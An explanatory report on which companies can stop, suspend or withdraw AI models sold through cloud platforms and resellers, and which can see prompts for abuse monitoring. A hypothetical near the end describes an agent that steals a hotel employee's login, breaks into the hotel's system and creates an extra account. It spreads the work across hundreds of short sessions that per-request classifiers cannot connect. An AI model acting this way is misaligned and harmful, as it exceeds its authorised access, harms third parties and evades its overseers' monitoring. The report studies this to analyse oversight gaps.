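# Who Can Stop an AI Model Served Through a Cloud Platform or Reseller

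## Who are the parties when a model is sold through a cloud, and what counts as stopping it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Only a few companies train them, but many others sell access to them. An airline that wants to use Claude can open an account with Anthropic. It can also get the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, which it may already use for other work, or through an intermediary that forwards its requests to one of those clouds.

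Buying a model through a cloud platform is convenient, mainly because the customer gets one bill and one set of logins and audit records. It also puts several companies between the person typing a question and the company that trained the model. If the model has to stop because somebody is abusing it, it turns out to be dangerous, or a government orders it, there is no one obvious place to turn it off. Who can stop it depends on where each company sits in the chain and on what counts as stopping it.

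### The path of one request

Suppose the airline runs a help chatbot on its website, and a traveller asks it to rebook a missed connection. The traveller is the end user. The airline is the customer, because it holds the account and has built the model into its own product. Its software takes the traveller's message, adds some standing instructions (a "system prompt", perhaps telling the model never to promise a refund) and sends everything on through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Those instructions belong to the airline, which can rewrite them at any time. They are not part of the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a boundary between a model and the system around it, counts system prompts as part of the system.

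The request may next pass through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to one of several companies able to answer them. The gateway OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers through a single address. It treats the choice of model and the choice of provider as independent decisions. The airline normally picks the model, and the gateway picks the provider unless the airline overrides that default, so the airline need not know in advance whose servers will answer a given request. A gateway that charges for access is also a reseller, a company that sells access to a model it did not develop. Other resellers do not forward requests and might only set up a cloud account for a client and add a margin.

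The request reaches the platform, the cloud service through which the customer gets the model, either through the gateway or directly from the airline. The platform checks the account and its permissions, records the usage for billing and passes the request to a server. The operator is whoever runs that server. The platform and the operator are often, but not always, the same company. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs the servers behind Bedrock, while Anthropic runs those behind a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, according to AWS's *Build AI agents that scale*.

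The server holds the model's weights. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training consists largely of adjusting these numbers repeatedly to improve the network's outputs. After release, the weights usually stay fixed. Running the finished network to get an answer is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) gives the example of a person who asks for a travel plan, and the model generates an itinerary using what it learned in training about geography, transport and food. The server handles the traveller's rebooking request the same way, running the text through the weights and sending the answer back up the chain to the airline's website.

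A model does nothing between requests. Its weights are stored numbers, and to stop the model, somebody has to keep requests from reaching it or remove its weights from the machines. The weights can be copied exactly, so the same model can be stored on many servers belonging to different companies, and each copy works without the others.

The developer, which trained the model, may never handle the request. Bedrock runs each developer's models in dedicated AWS accounts, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that the developers cannot access those accounts.

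One company can fill several of these roles, which makes it easier to say who can stop the model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) uses ChatGPT as its example: OpenAI developed the model, hosts it and provides the application, though it may rent the servers from a cloud provider. The French developer Mistral instead had Microsoft host its Mistral Large model on Azure, so the answer there involves at least two companies.

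Open-weight models are a separate problem because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them afterwards. The question of who can stop a hosted model matters most where only a few companies hold the weights.

### Four sizes of stop

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists what a developer can do about a model that proves dangerous after release. The measures range from blocking particular users, through limiting the number of requests, removing features and banning particular uses, to a complete shutdown. For a model sold through a cloud, it helps to sort stops by who loses access, which gives four sizes.

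The smallest way to stop a model is to refuse one request. The model may decline to answer, or a filter may block the incoming text or the outgoing answer. Any company on the path that can read the text, including the airline, could install such a filter. Nothing else changes, so the same traveller can try again a second later. Bengio and colleagues report that users still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

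A suspension cuts off one customer for a time. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that vendors document for models in use, reports that Anthropic's safeguards team can slow, suspend or end an organisation's access for breaking the company's usage policy. It adds that Anthropic has not published its enforcement criteria in full. Suspending the airline stops its chatbot without affecting other customers. But a suspension applies to an account, and the account holder may not be the one misusing the model. If one traveller misuses the chatbot, suspending the airline cuts off all its travellers. If the airline's requests go through a gateway's account, the platform may see only the gateway, and a suspension would then cut off every customer behind it. O'Brien and colleagues make the related point that paying users are easier to identify than the users of an application built on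 top of the model.

Withdrawing a model from one platform removes it for all of that platform's customers. If Bedrock drops a model, it can still run on Vertex AI and the developer's own API, which use other copies on other machines. In 2025, errors in the software that directs requests to servers degraded Claude's answers, and Anthropic had to get the repair onto each cloud. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the completed repair to 16 September on Vertex AI and 18 September on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Claude runs on three different hardware platforms. The two-day gap suggests that a change does not reach every platform at once, but it is weak evidence about how long a withdrawal would take, because turning a model off is probably quicker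 than repairing it.

The broadest way to stop a model is to withdraw it everywhere. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to remove two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users while leaving its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In earlier, smaller cases, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once thousands of applications use it.

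Real cases will not always fit these sizes. A developer can remove a model for everyone except a list of approved customers, such as hospitals or outside testers. It can also slow a customer's service without cutting it off. Retirement, the scheduled end of a model's availability, has the same effect on a customer as withdrawal, except that the customer gets notice and time to move.

### Why the rest keeps running

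A filter blocks a piece of text, a suspension blocks an account, and a withdrawal removes the model from one platform or from all of them. If the airline switches off its chatbot, the weights stay on the operator's servers and other customers can still use the model. The chatbot stays on the airline's website but returns errors if the operator removes the weights instead.

A request to a stopped model may not return an error, because much of the software in the chain is built to keep answers coming when one supplier fails. When a provider reports a server error or rejects a request for exceeding its rate limit, OpenRouter by default sends the request to the next provider serving the same model. A customer can also list backup models, which OpenRouter will try after an outage or even after a moderation system flags the request. This automatic rerouting, called fallback, is useful when a server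 breaks, but it can also keep a model available through another provider after somebody has stopped it on purpose. A customer that wants to prevent this can restrict its requests to named providers and turn fallback off.

Withdrawing a model closes off access but leaves the weights intact unless somebody takes the further step of erasing them. O'Brien and colleagues list pulling a model from the market, cutting power to the machines, and destroying the model's data as separate measures. The June 2026 case illustrates the difference, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was back on 1 July, nineteen days after the withdrawal.

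In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic undertook to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could offer them again. It retired Claude Opus 3 under that commitment on 5 January 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The policy makes a mistaken withdrawal easy to undo, but it also means that someone could restart a stopped model. The commitment does not address what a cloud provider does with the copies on its own servers.

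### Ability, right, duty and knowledge

"Who can stop it?" runs together four questions that have different answers.

Technical ability is the simplest of them. A company has it if it controls something that could halt inference. The operator nearly always does, since it runs the machines. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected cloud companies to share with developers the ability to remove a model completely, depending on their legal and technical permissions, but expected only developers to be able to restrict particular features. That was a general forecast, and arrangements differ between cloud products.

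A contractual right is permission, under an agreement, to use a control or to make someone else use it. A developer does not automatically get such a right over another company's servers by training a model, so O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to write these measures into their contracts with customers, and to require any partner holding the weights to carry out the developer's decision to restrict or remove a model.

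Legal duties and powers to stop a model come from outside the contract. A statute may require a company to stop a model or let a public authority order it to, but many official documents do neither. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sorts laws, standards and company policies by who has the authority to halt an AI system and what they may halt. It includes the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, which calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The entry lists no external authority, so even if a company followed the framework fully, no outsider would gain the power to order a stop.

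The last question is whether the company knows that a stop is needed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how each party has only part of this knowledge. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how people will use them. Users know what they are doing with the model but may not know about those failures. Between them are the businesses that adapt the model to a particular job, which are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the term "accountability horizon", which Cobbe and colleagues coined in 2023 for the limited view each company has beyond its own contractual partners.

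Privacy engineering deliberately limits further what a cloud provider can see. AWS says that the design of Mantle, its newer inference engine for Bedrock, leaves AWS staff no technical means of reaching customer data. Bedrock may still use automated tools to detect abuse and, in limited circumstances, store or review inputs and outputs, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. But a company can have the power to shut off a model and still be unable, by its own design, to read most of what the model is doing.

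Legal writers have noticed that in chains like this, the company responsible for a product may not be the one that controls it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) looks at specialist AI firms whose products other companies' software calls on automatically. Such a firm can remain answerable to its clients even after that software starts deciding when to use its product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that whoever controls the layer that failed should be liable, and that owning the finished system should not make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. That seems a fair way to assign blame after a failure, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a model if they lacked it at the time.

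In a hypothetical case, Larkfield trains a model and licenses it to a cloud company, Brannock, which runs it on its own servers. Under their agreement, Larkfield may demand the model's removal at any time, and Brannock must comply within 24 hours of receiving notice. Late one Saturday, Larkfield's researchers discover that a short, easily copied prompt gets the model to write working malware. Larkfield turns the model off on its own API within minutes, but it has no login to Brannock's servers, so it sends a notice to the address in the contract. Brannock's weekend staff could remove the model almost as fast, but nobody opens the notice until Sunday afternoon, which doesn't breach the agreement. Until then, the model keeps answering Brannock's customers because Larkfield can only demand its removal, and the Brannock staff who could remove it don't know about the problem.

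## Who runs the servers in each hosting arrangement?

Larkfield could do no more than send a notice, because Brannock ran the servers. Real developers are in the same position with some products but not others, and the product names don't reliably show which. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude in seven arrangements: its own API, two products on AWS, two on Google Cloud and two in Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic runs the servers in five of them, AWS in one and Google in one.

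A customer may well not know which product it has. For example, an airline that buys Claude through AWS gets an AWS bill with either one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, a page shows Google Cloud customers how to tell which of the two versions they use.

### Anthropic's own API

With the first-party API, Anthropic issues the keys, bills the customer and runs the inference. It can refuse a request, suspend the customer or withdraw a model without asking anyone else.

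A company can run servers it doesn't own. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would get access to up to one million TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to train Claude models and serve them to customers. The deal covers well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. So some requests to Anthropic's own API presumably run on Google's machines, even when the airline sending them has never opened a Google account.

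When Anthropic runs Claude on Google's machines, Google's position is roughly a landlord's. It could stop those copies of Claude by cutting the power or blocking Anthropic's access to the machines. But that would also stop everything else Anthropic runs there, including models nobody had complained about, while copies on other companies' hardware would keep running. To stop one model or cut off one customer, Google would have to ask Anthropic.

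### Claude Platform on AWS

AWS sells Claude in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, they differ mainly in who operates the service and which features it includes. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the path of a request. The airline's software sends it to an AWS address with the airline's AWS credentials. AWS checks the credentials and their permissions, creates a signed token that identifies the airline, and forwards the token to Anthropic. Anthropic's servers then run the model. The token service is off by default in AWS accounts, and every request fails until the customer turns it on. Anthropic calls this the most common setup error. Control of sign-in is therefore enough to cut off the airline, even when Anthropic's servers are working.

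AWS can therefore refuse a request by rejecting the credentials, and Anthropic can refuse it by declining to run the model. Anthropic also manages the rate limits, so it can slow a customer without AWS's help. It can withdraw one model on its own servers and leave the rest running. It is less clear whether AWS could block a single Claude model for everyone at the sign-in stage or would have to close the whole product.

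According to AWS, Anthropic processes the customer's data outside AWS, in a place Anthropic chooses. Anthropic warns that requests may go to its "primary cloud" and that parts of the service may move without notice. AWS could therefore be selling access to a model running on a competitor's hardware, and it has no obvious way to reach the servers.

Anthropic and AWS agree that Anthropic operates the service, but they describe their roles in handling data a little differently. Anthropic names itself as the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) for prompts and answers, and says AWS handles only billing and identity information. AWS lists both companies as data processors in its comparison of the products. This leaves some doubt about how much of a request AWS handles as it passes through.

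Signing up through AWS also creates a new Anthropic organisation, separate from any the customer already has. If the airline also had a direct account with Anthropic, Anthropic would presumably have to suspend each one. The customer may itself be an intermediary, such as OpenRouter, the gateway described earlier, which was among the customers Anthropic quoted at the launch. If the airline's request goes through OpenRouter and then through this product, the airline, OpenRouter, AWS and Anthropic can each refuse it.

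### Amazon Bedrock

AWS runs the inference on Bedrock, so Anthropic has to ask AWS to stop a model there. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure on which the model runs.

AWS maintains this separation through the dedicated accounts mentioned earlier, which it calls model deployment accounts. Each AWS account has its own storage, logins and permissions. Outsiders can't enter one unless they are granted access, and AWS grants developers none. Poolside, another developer with models on Bedrock, says the models are encrypted while in storage there. When the airline sends a request, Bedrock runs it through the copy of the model in that account. The traffic stays on AWS's network, and the exchange doesn't need a working connection to Anthropic.

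AWS presents this arrangement as a privacy measure. A bank using the model, for example, knows that Anthropic has no access and can't read its prompts. The same lack of access also keeps Anthropic from shutting the model down. If Anthropic closed its own API, nothing in this design would stop the copy on Bedrock.

AWS clearly has software that can switch off one model for one account, and the best evidence is its rules on stored data. Some developers allow their models on Bedrock only if AWS staff can review what customers do with them. AWS's *Data retention* lists Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among these models. If a customer has not agreed to the review, the model is marked "unavailable" on one of Bedrock's two endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests. On the other endpoint, the customer's requests return an error. Other customers are unaffected. Using similar software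 to switch off a model for everyone does not seem like a large step, although AWS does not describe how it would withdraw a model.

The review rule also gives Anthropic some influence on Bedrock, because Anthropic set the condition and AWS enforces it. There are a few other conditions of this kind:

- Anthropic decides which customers may use Claude with zero data retention.
- A customer can ask for up to 5 million input tokens a minute (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes) and 500,000 output tokens. Beyond that it needs Anthropic's approval. The default is 2 million input tokens.
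- Anthropic requires first-time customers to describe their intended use. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, and the requirement doesn't apply at all on the newer endpoint, so this is closer to a record than a gate.

AWS also sets its own access criteria for each Claude model. For example, every Bedrock customer can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 requires verification.

These conditions all work in advance. They let Anthropic shape who gets access, and perhaps refuse a very large customer more capacity, but they don't help much when a model that thousands of customers already use turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic then has to contact AWS, and AWS has to act. A shutdown may have to cover many regions, since Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions in which customers can call Claude on the newer endpoint. The two endpoints also offer different models, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos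 5.2 available only on the older one. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says both endpoints use the same inference engine, so AWS may have one central place to turn a model off, but that is a guess.

Both companies recommend Bedrock to organisations that need certain US government security approvals, such as FedRAMP High, a standard for cloud services that handle sensitive federal data. Some of the most sensitive work therefore goes to the arrangement that gives the developer the least direct control, even without counting isolated government networks.

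### Google Cloud

The older of Google's two arrangements works much like Bedrock. The airline sends its requests to Google's Agent Platform, the newer name for Vertex AI, where Google runs Claude as a managed service. Google sets the quotas, bills the airline and controls sign-in. It can refuse a request or withdraw a model on its own, while Anthropic, as far as the public documents show, would have to ask Google to do either.

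Google also decides when to retire each Claude model, and its dates can differ from Anthropic's. For example, Anthropic currently lists Claude Opus 4.5 as deprecated (due to be retired) in Microsoft Foundry, but not in the Google-managed service. A developer's decision to retire a model does not automatically apply to a copy that another company runs.

Anthropic says that its staff cannot access the Bedrock infrastructure, but it includes no equivalent statement in its guide to the Google-managed service. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, describes the service as "in-boundary", which suggests that requests stay inside Google's systems. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic can control these servers remotely, but does not rule it out.

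In October 2026 Google added a version of Claude that Anthropic manages. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing it as the Claude API, "run by Anthropic and reached through your Google Cloud project". Customers subscribe through Google's marketplace and sign in with Google credentials. The arrangement resembles Claude Platform on AWS, except that inference runs on Google Cloud, as Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states. Google therefore handles sign-in and billing and supplies the machines, while Anthropic runs the model. Either company can refuse a request, and Anthropic can withdraw the model without Google's involvement.

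If Anthropic discovered a serious fault in a Claude model, it could turn the model off itself in one Google Cloud product but would have to ask Google to turn it off in the other. A customer might not notice from its Google bill that there are two products.

### Microsoft Foundry

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs the model in both of Microsoft's options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", and the names refer only to whose machines it uses. Microsoft confirms that in the Azure option Anthropic operates the inference, processes the data and makes the service guarantee to customers. That the two companies give the same account is some evidence for it, since each would have a reason to object if the other gave it responsibility for a system it did not run.

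Anthropic's Foundry list has 18 Claude models. All of them, including every Fable and Mythos model, are available on Anthropic's machines, but only seven are also available on Azure's. For those seven, Azure is the default, so a customer who doesn't change the settings gets a service that Anthropic runs on Microsoft's hardware.

Anthropic can refuse a request or withdraw a model under either option. Foundry also follows Anthropic's retirement schedule, unlike the Google-managed service. Microsoft can also refuse a request, because it controls the sign-in and the address to which the airline's software sends requests. Both companies handle every request, so each response carries two identification numbers, one of them from Azure's traffic-management system. Anthropic asks customers to quote both so that support staff can find the request in both companies' systems.

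Microsoft owns the Azure machines that run copies of Claude, so it could presumably turn those machines off. Neither company explains whether Microsoft's staff could stop one model there and leave the others running. If they did stop the Azure copy, customers could switch to the Anthropic-hosted one by creating a new deployment and changing a name in their software, unless Microsoft also blocked access to that copy.

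### Cutting access without touching the model

In four of the seven arrangements, Anthropic runs the model while a cloud company decides who may sign in. The cloud company can refuse access to the model, but it can't shut down the servers. A traveller using an airline's chatbot would notice little difference, because the chatbot fails whether the refusal happens at sign-in or at the server.

The seller can cut off access only to its own product. If AWS closed Claude Platform on AWS to the airline, the airline could still use the first-party API if it had an account there. Anthropic notes that Claude Platform on AWS uses separate computing capacity from the first-party API and Bedrock, so customers can run on more than one and switch if one fails. As the company running the model, Anthropic could turn it off in all five arrangements that it operates. To stop the model everywhere, it would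 then need to contact only AWS and Google.

Controlling sign-in is also less precise than checking each request. Credentials identify an account, and perhaps a user or project within it, but not what the traveller has asked the model to do. AWS could cut off the airline over a complaint or an unpaid bill without knowing anything about its prompts. Some company on the path has to examine the text to refuse a dangerous request and still allow the harmless one that follows. Microsoft offers a tool in Foundry that can block responses that break a customer's rules, so a company that controls sign-in can add this ability, but the login system doesn't include it.

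Billing is an even slower way to stop use. Azure meters Claude use by the hour but sends the invoice monthly, after the use, so a missed payment won't stop requests immediately. AWS requires a valid payment method for marketplace purchases, which could keep a new customer out. The public documents also leave open whether removing Claude from a cloud's marketplace would cut off existing subscribers or only prevent new subscriptions.

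Anthropic can refuse to answer the airline's requests on Claude Platform on AWS, but it can't lock the airline out of AWS. The same AWS login may still give the airline access to Claude on Bedrock, where AWS, not Anthropic, controls both the sign-in and the inference.

### OpenAI's models

OpenAI also sells its models through several clouds, but the public record is less complete, and it is clearest for Bedrock. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* describes the latest GPT models, Claude and open-weight models as running on the same Bedrock inference engine. AWS's rule about deployment accounts covers every developer, so OpenAI should be in the same position on Bedrock as Anthropic. AWS can refuse a request or withdraw a GPT model directly, but OpenAI has to ask AWS to do it.

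Microsoft probably runs the servers for OpenAI's models on Azure, since it sells the models as its own product, Azure OpenAI. The branding is only weak evidence, because Microsoft also sells Claude in Foundry and does not run it. Microsoft can at least refuse requests at sign-in. It is unclear whether OpenAI can directly stop a model there.

Google Cloud began a private preview of three OpenAI models on 21 October 2026. Digital Matters reports that the models run on dedicated Google infrastructure, but that neither company had said who operates the serving software day to day. OpenAI promised customers Google's access controls and infrastructure, so Google checks the login and owns the machines, but that does not establish who could turn off the models. Nor can customers tell who runs a model from being billed through a cloud marketplace. Google sells the OpenAI models through its marketplace,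 as it does the version of Claude that Anthropic manages, but the AWS marketplace also has product numbers for older Claude models on Bedrock, which AWS runs itself.

### Open-weight models that a cloud runs by itself

Bedrock also offers OpenAI's open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* states that all Bedrock users can access them without a marketplace subscription. AWS runs them on its own servers, with its own sign-in, and needs nothing from OpenAI to keep them running. OpenAI therefore has much less control over the gpt-oss models on Bedrock than over the GPT models there whose weights it keeps private.

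This leaves the developer of an open-weight model with less control than Anthropic has on Bedrock. Anthropic can't access the servers, but it can attach conditions to its models and could refuse to supply the next one. The open-weight developer can only withhold future models. If it found a dangerous fault in a released model, it could publish a warning and ask AWS to act. It would also have to ask every other cloud provider that had downloaded the model, and it might not know which ones had.

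AWS can refuse requests to an open-weight model, or remove it from Bedrock, without consulting the developer. A customer can also block the model within its own account by listing the model's ID in its access rules. Neither step affects a copy on someone else's machines. A handful of companies acting together could stop every authorised copy of a closed model like Claude, but there is no complete list of the companies running an open-weight model like gpt-oss-120b.

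The last column of the table covers technical ability only, not what a contract allows or requires.

| Arrangement | Who runs the servers | Who controls sign-in | Who can withdraw the model unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic, partly on rented machines | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic; AWS could close the product, but it is unclear whether it could block one model |
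| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google; Anthropic probably has no direct control |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic, on Google's machines | Google | Anthropic; Google could close the product |
| Claude in Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | Microsoft | Anthropic; Microsoft could close access, but its control over single models is unclear |
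| Claude in Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic; Microsoft could close access |
| OpenAI's GPT models on Azure | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft; OpenAI's control is unclear |
| OpenAI's GPT models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI's GPT models on Google Cloud (preview) | Unclear | Google | Unclear; Google could close access |
| Open-weight models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, but only from Bedrock |

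## Who can see that a deployment needs stopping?

AWS can withdraw Claude from Bedrock without asking anyone, but it needs a reason, and that reason will often be in the prompts and answers. Which company can read them depends on the platform, the model and sometimes the customer.

Companies look for abuse in two ways. While the model is answering, they can run each request through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless or probably malicious. They can also keep prompts and answers for a few weeks so that software or staff can compare many of them. Platforms differ mostly in what they keep and who may read it.

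### Bedrock

AWS keeps no content from most of the Claude models on Bedrock. With Claude Opus 4.8, for example, AWS stores no prompts or answers, whatever retention setting the customer picks. If its automated checks detect apparent child sexual abuse images, AWS may still block the request, keep the image for review and report it to the authorities.

AWS keeps more data for some newer models. With OpenAI's closed models, it stores content flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days and runs further automated analysis on it. With Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read flagged traffic. Fable 5.2 also requires human review. AWS does not share any of this content with the developer.

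If the checks suggest a violation, AWS emails the address on the customer's account to ask about it and may suspend the customer if nobody replies. An airline that registered its account under an employee who has since left could easily miss the message.

Anthropic was supposed to get more data at first. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, AWS required Bedrock customers to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic and warned that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that data retained from Bedrock stays in AWS. The security research firm Securosis pointed out the conflict and suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data inside AWS's storage.

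AWS had changed the rule by the time Fable 5.1 reached Bedrock. IT Brief Australia describes a new setting under which Amazon's own staff review content. The old sharing setting still exists, but AWS no longer uses it to send content to developers.

### Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot

In Foundry, Anthropic runs the model under both hosting options, so it receives the prompts directly. If the airline picks "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic reviews the content flagged by its safety systems and stores that content on Azure machines. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure. Anthropic can therefore probably connect a flag to an account, although it does not say what the identifiers refer to. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* takes Microsoft's documentation to mean that flagged content can leave Azure for this review.

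Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos for 30 days. Microsoft knows who the customer is and how much it uses, but Anthropic does the safety review.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, offers several Claude models in one menu. GitHub (2026) says that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers, while the other Claude models run without retention. In a company account, an administrator must first turn on Fable 5. A programmer who then switches from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 also lets Anthropic keep a copy of any code in the prompt.

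### Google Cloud

Google Cloud puts the most capable models from other developers in a category called "Advanced AI". It includes every version of Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts and responses for these models and keeps them for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the ones that classifiers flag. These rules do not cover ordinary use of Claude Opus. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier flags something suspicious, but it may then keep them for up to 90 days.

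Google and the developers both run automated tools on the Advanced AI logs. In August 2026 Google Cloud mentioned only its own tools, so the developers' role appears to be new. It is unclear whether developers receive the full text, only a score, or something in between.

Google Cloud also tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Securosis found the same conflict at AWS. Neither Google nor Anthropic has cleared it up for Google Cloud, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's staff can read a Fable prompt that an airline sends through Google.

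### OpenAI's models on Azure

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure and states that they do not interact with any service OpenAI runs, so it is fairly clear that Microsoft operates the servers. Microsoft also states that customers' prompts and the models' answers are not available to OpenAI.

Microsoft filters each request as it arrives. Separate software looks for signs of recurring abuse and, if it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. An AI model normally reviews the sample first, and Microsoft employees read it if necessary. They need a manager's approval and look up individual requests by number. Microsoft stores the text by customer resource, so a reviewer can tell whose it is.

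By default, OpenAI keeps logs from its own API for up to 30 days to check for abuse. It learns much less about how people use the same models on Azure.

### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed the request. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare it with others. Azure has a similar option, in which Microsoft doesn't store prompts for abuse monitoring or let staff read them. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" as a result.

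Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes the data that remains under the arrangement for OpenAI's flagship models, mainly operational and billing data such as token counts and response times. This data could show that an account suddenly became busy at 3 a.m., but not what it was doing.

OpenAI must approve each of these exemptions on Google Cloud, much as Anthropic has a say in them on Bedrock. So a developer may help decide whether a platform can read prompts, even if the developer can't read them itself.

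On its own API, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read the content its classifiers flag. But it has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would also warn a customer that was deliberately misusing the model.

### An agent that goes wrong one small step at a time

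Suppose the airline sets up an agent, a model that works through a task on its own using software tools, to match its bookings against a hotel chain's records. The hotel's system refuses some of its queries. Overnight, the agent searches old support tickets, finds a hotel employee's login, uses it to fetch the missing records, and adds a second user in case the first stops working. It spreads this over 3,000 requests in several hundred short sessions. One request is for a list of tickets about login trouble, and another is for the meaning of an error message. Each looks like routine office work, even though the agent is using them to break into the hotel chain's system.

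Because the sessions are short, a classifier checking the latest request gets only a fragment of the activity each time. A model does not remember earlier requests, so software usually resends the conversation so far with each new message. In one long session, the latest request would therefore include much of the activity.

The airline is best placed to notice, if it keeps logs. Anthropic advises Foundry customers to keep logs of at least the last 30 days of activity. Google Cloud gives its Claude customers similar advice, although Google's logging feature is off unless the customer turns it on. The airline also knows which department started the agent. The table shows what the other companies would have the next morning, assuming the customer has no exemption from retention and no classifier flagged any individual request.

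| Arrangement | What the developer has | What the platform or seller has | Who could identify the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Anthropic's own API | All the text | No platform involved | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 on Claude Platform on AWS | All the text | Sign-in and billing records | Anthropic and AWS |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock | Nothing | All the text | AWS |
| Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | Usage records | AWS |
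| GPT models on Bedrock | Nothing | Usage records | AWS |
| Fable 5 on Google Cloud, Google managed | Results from automated tools, possibly the text | All the text | Google; unclear for Anthropic |
| GPT Astra on Google Cloud | Results from automated tools | All the text | Google; unclear for OpenAI |
| Fable 5 in Foundry | All the text | Sign-in, usage and billing records | Microsoft, and probably Anthropic |
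| GPT models on Azure | Nothing | Perhaps a sample, if software notices a pattern | Microsoft |
| Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot | All the text | User and subscription records | GitHub; unclear for Anthropic |

For GPT models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only what a classifier has flagged. In this case no classifier flagged anything, so there is nothing to compare later. This retention helps with a customer who sends plainly harmful requests, but not much with an agent whose requests all look harmless.

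A company that has the text may still miss the problem. On Bedrock with Fable 5, AWS's software would have to connect several hundred sessions and recognise a break-in among the booking queries. If it did, AWS would know which account was involved, but perhaps not which of the airline's many programs was responsible. Anthropic, which may know better than anyone how its model tends to misbehave, would have no record of what happened that night.

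### Should the developer be able to read the prompts?

Many customers chose Bedrock because the developer couldn't read their prompts. Securosis argued that Bedrock's whole value lay in being neutral between customers and developers, and that the June rule ended that neutrality. Under that rule Anthropic became a "sub-processor", a further company handling the customer's data, so customers had to amend contracts and reconsider their legal basis for using it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a user with health data who had the necessary privacy agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. InfoQ also quotes a consultant who says a big Dutch bank does not allow Claude through Foundry because Anthropic processes the data there.

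Securosis also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad. This objection seems weaker. Keeping Anthropic out leaves one fewer company that could receive a demand, but AWS is also a US company, so the authorities could still demand the data from it.

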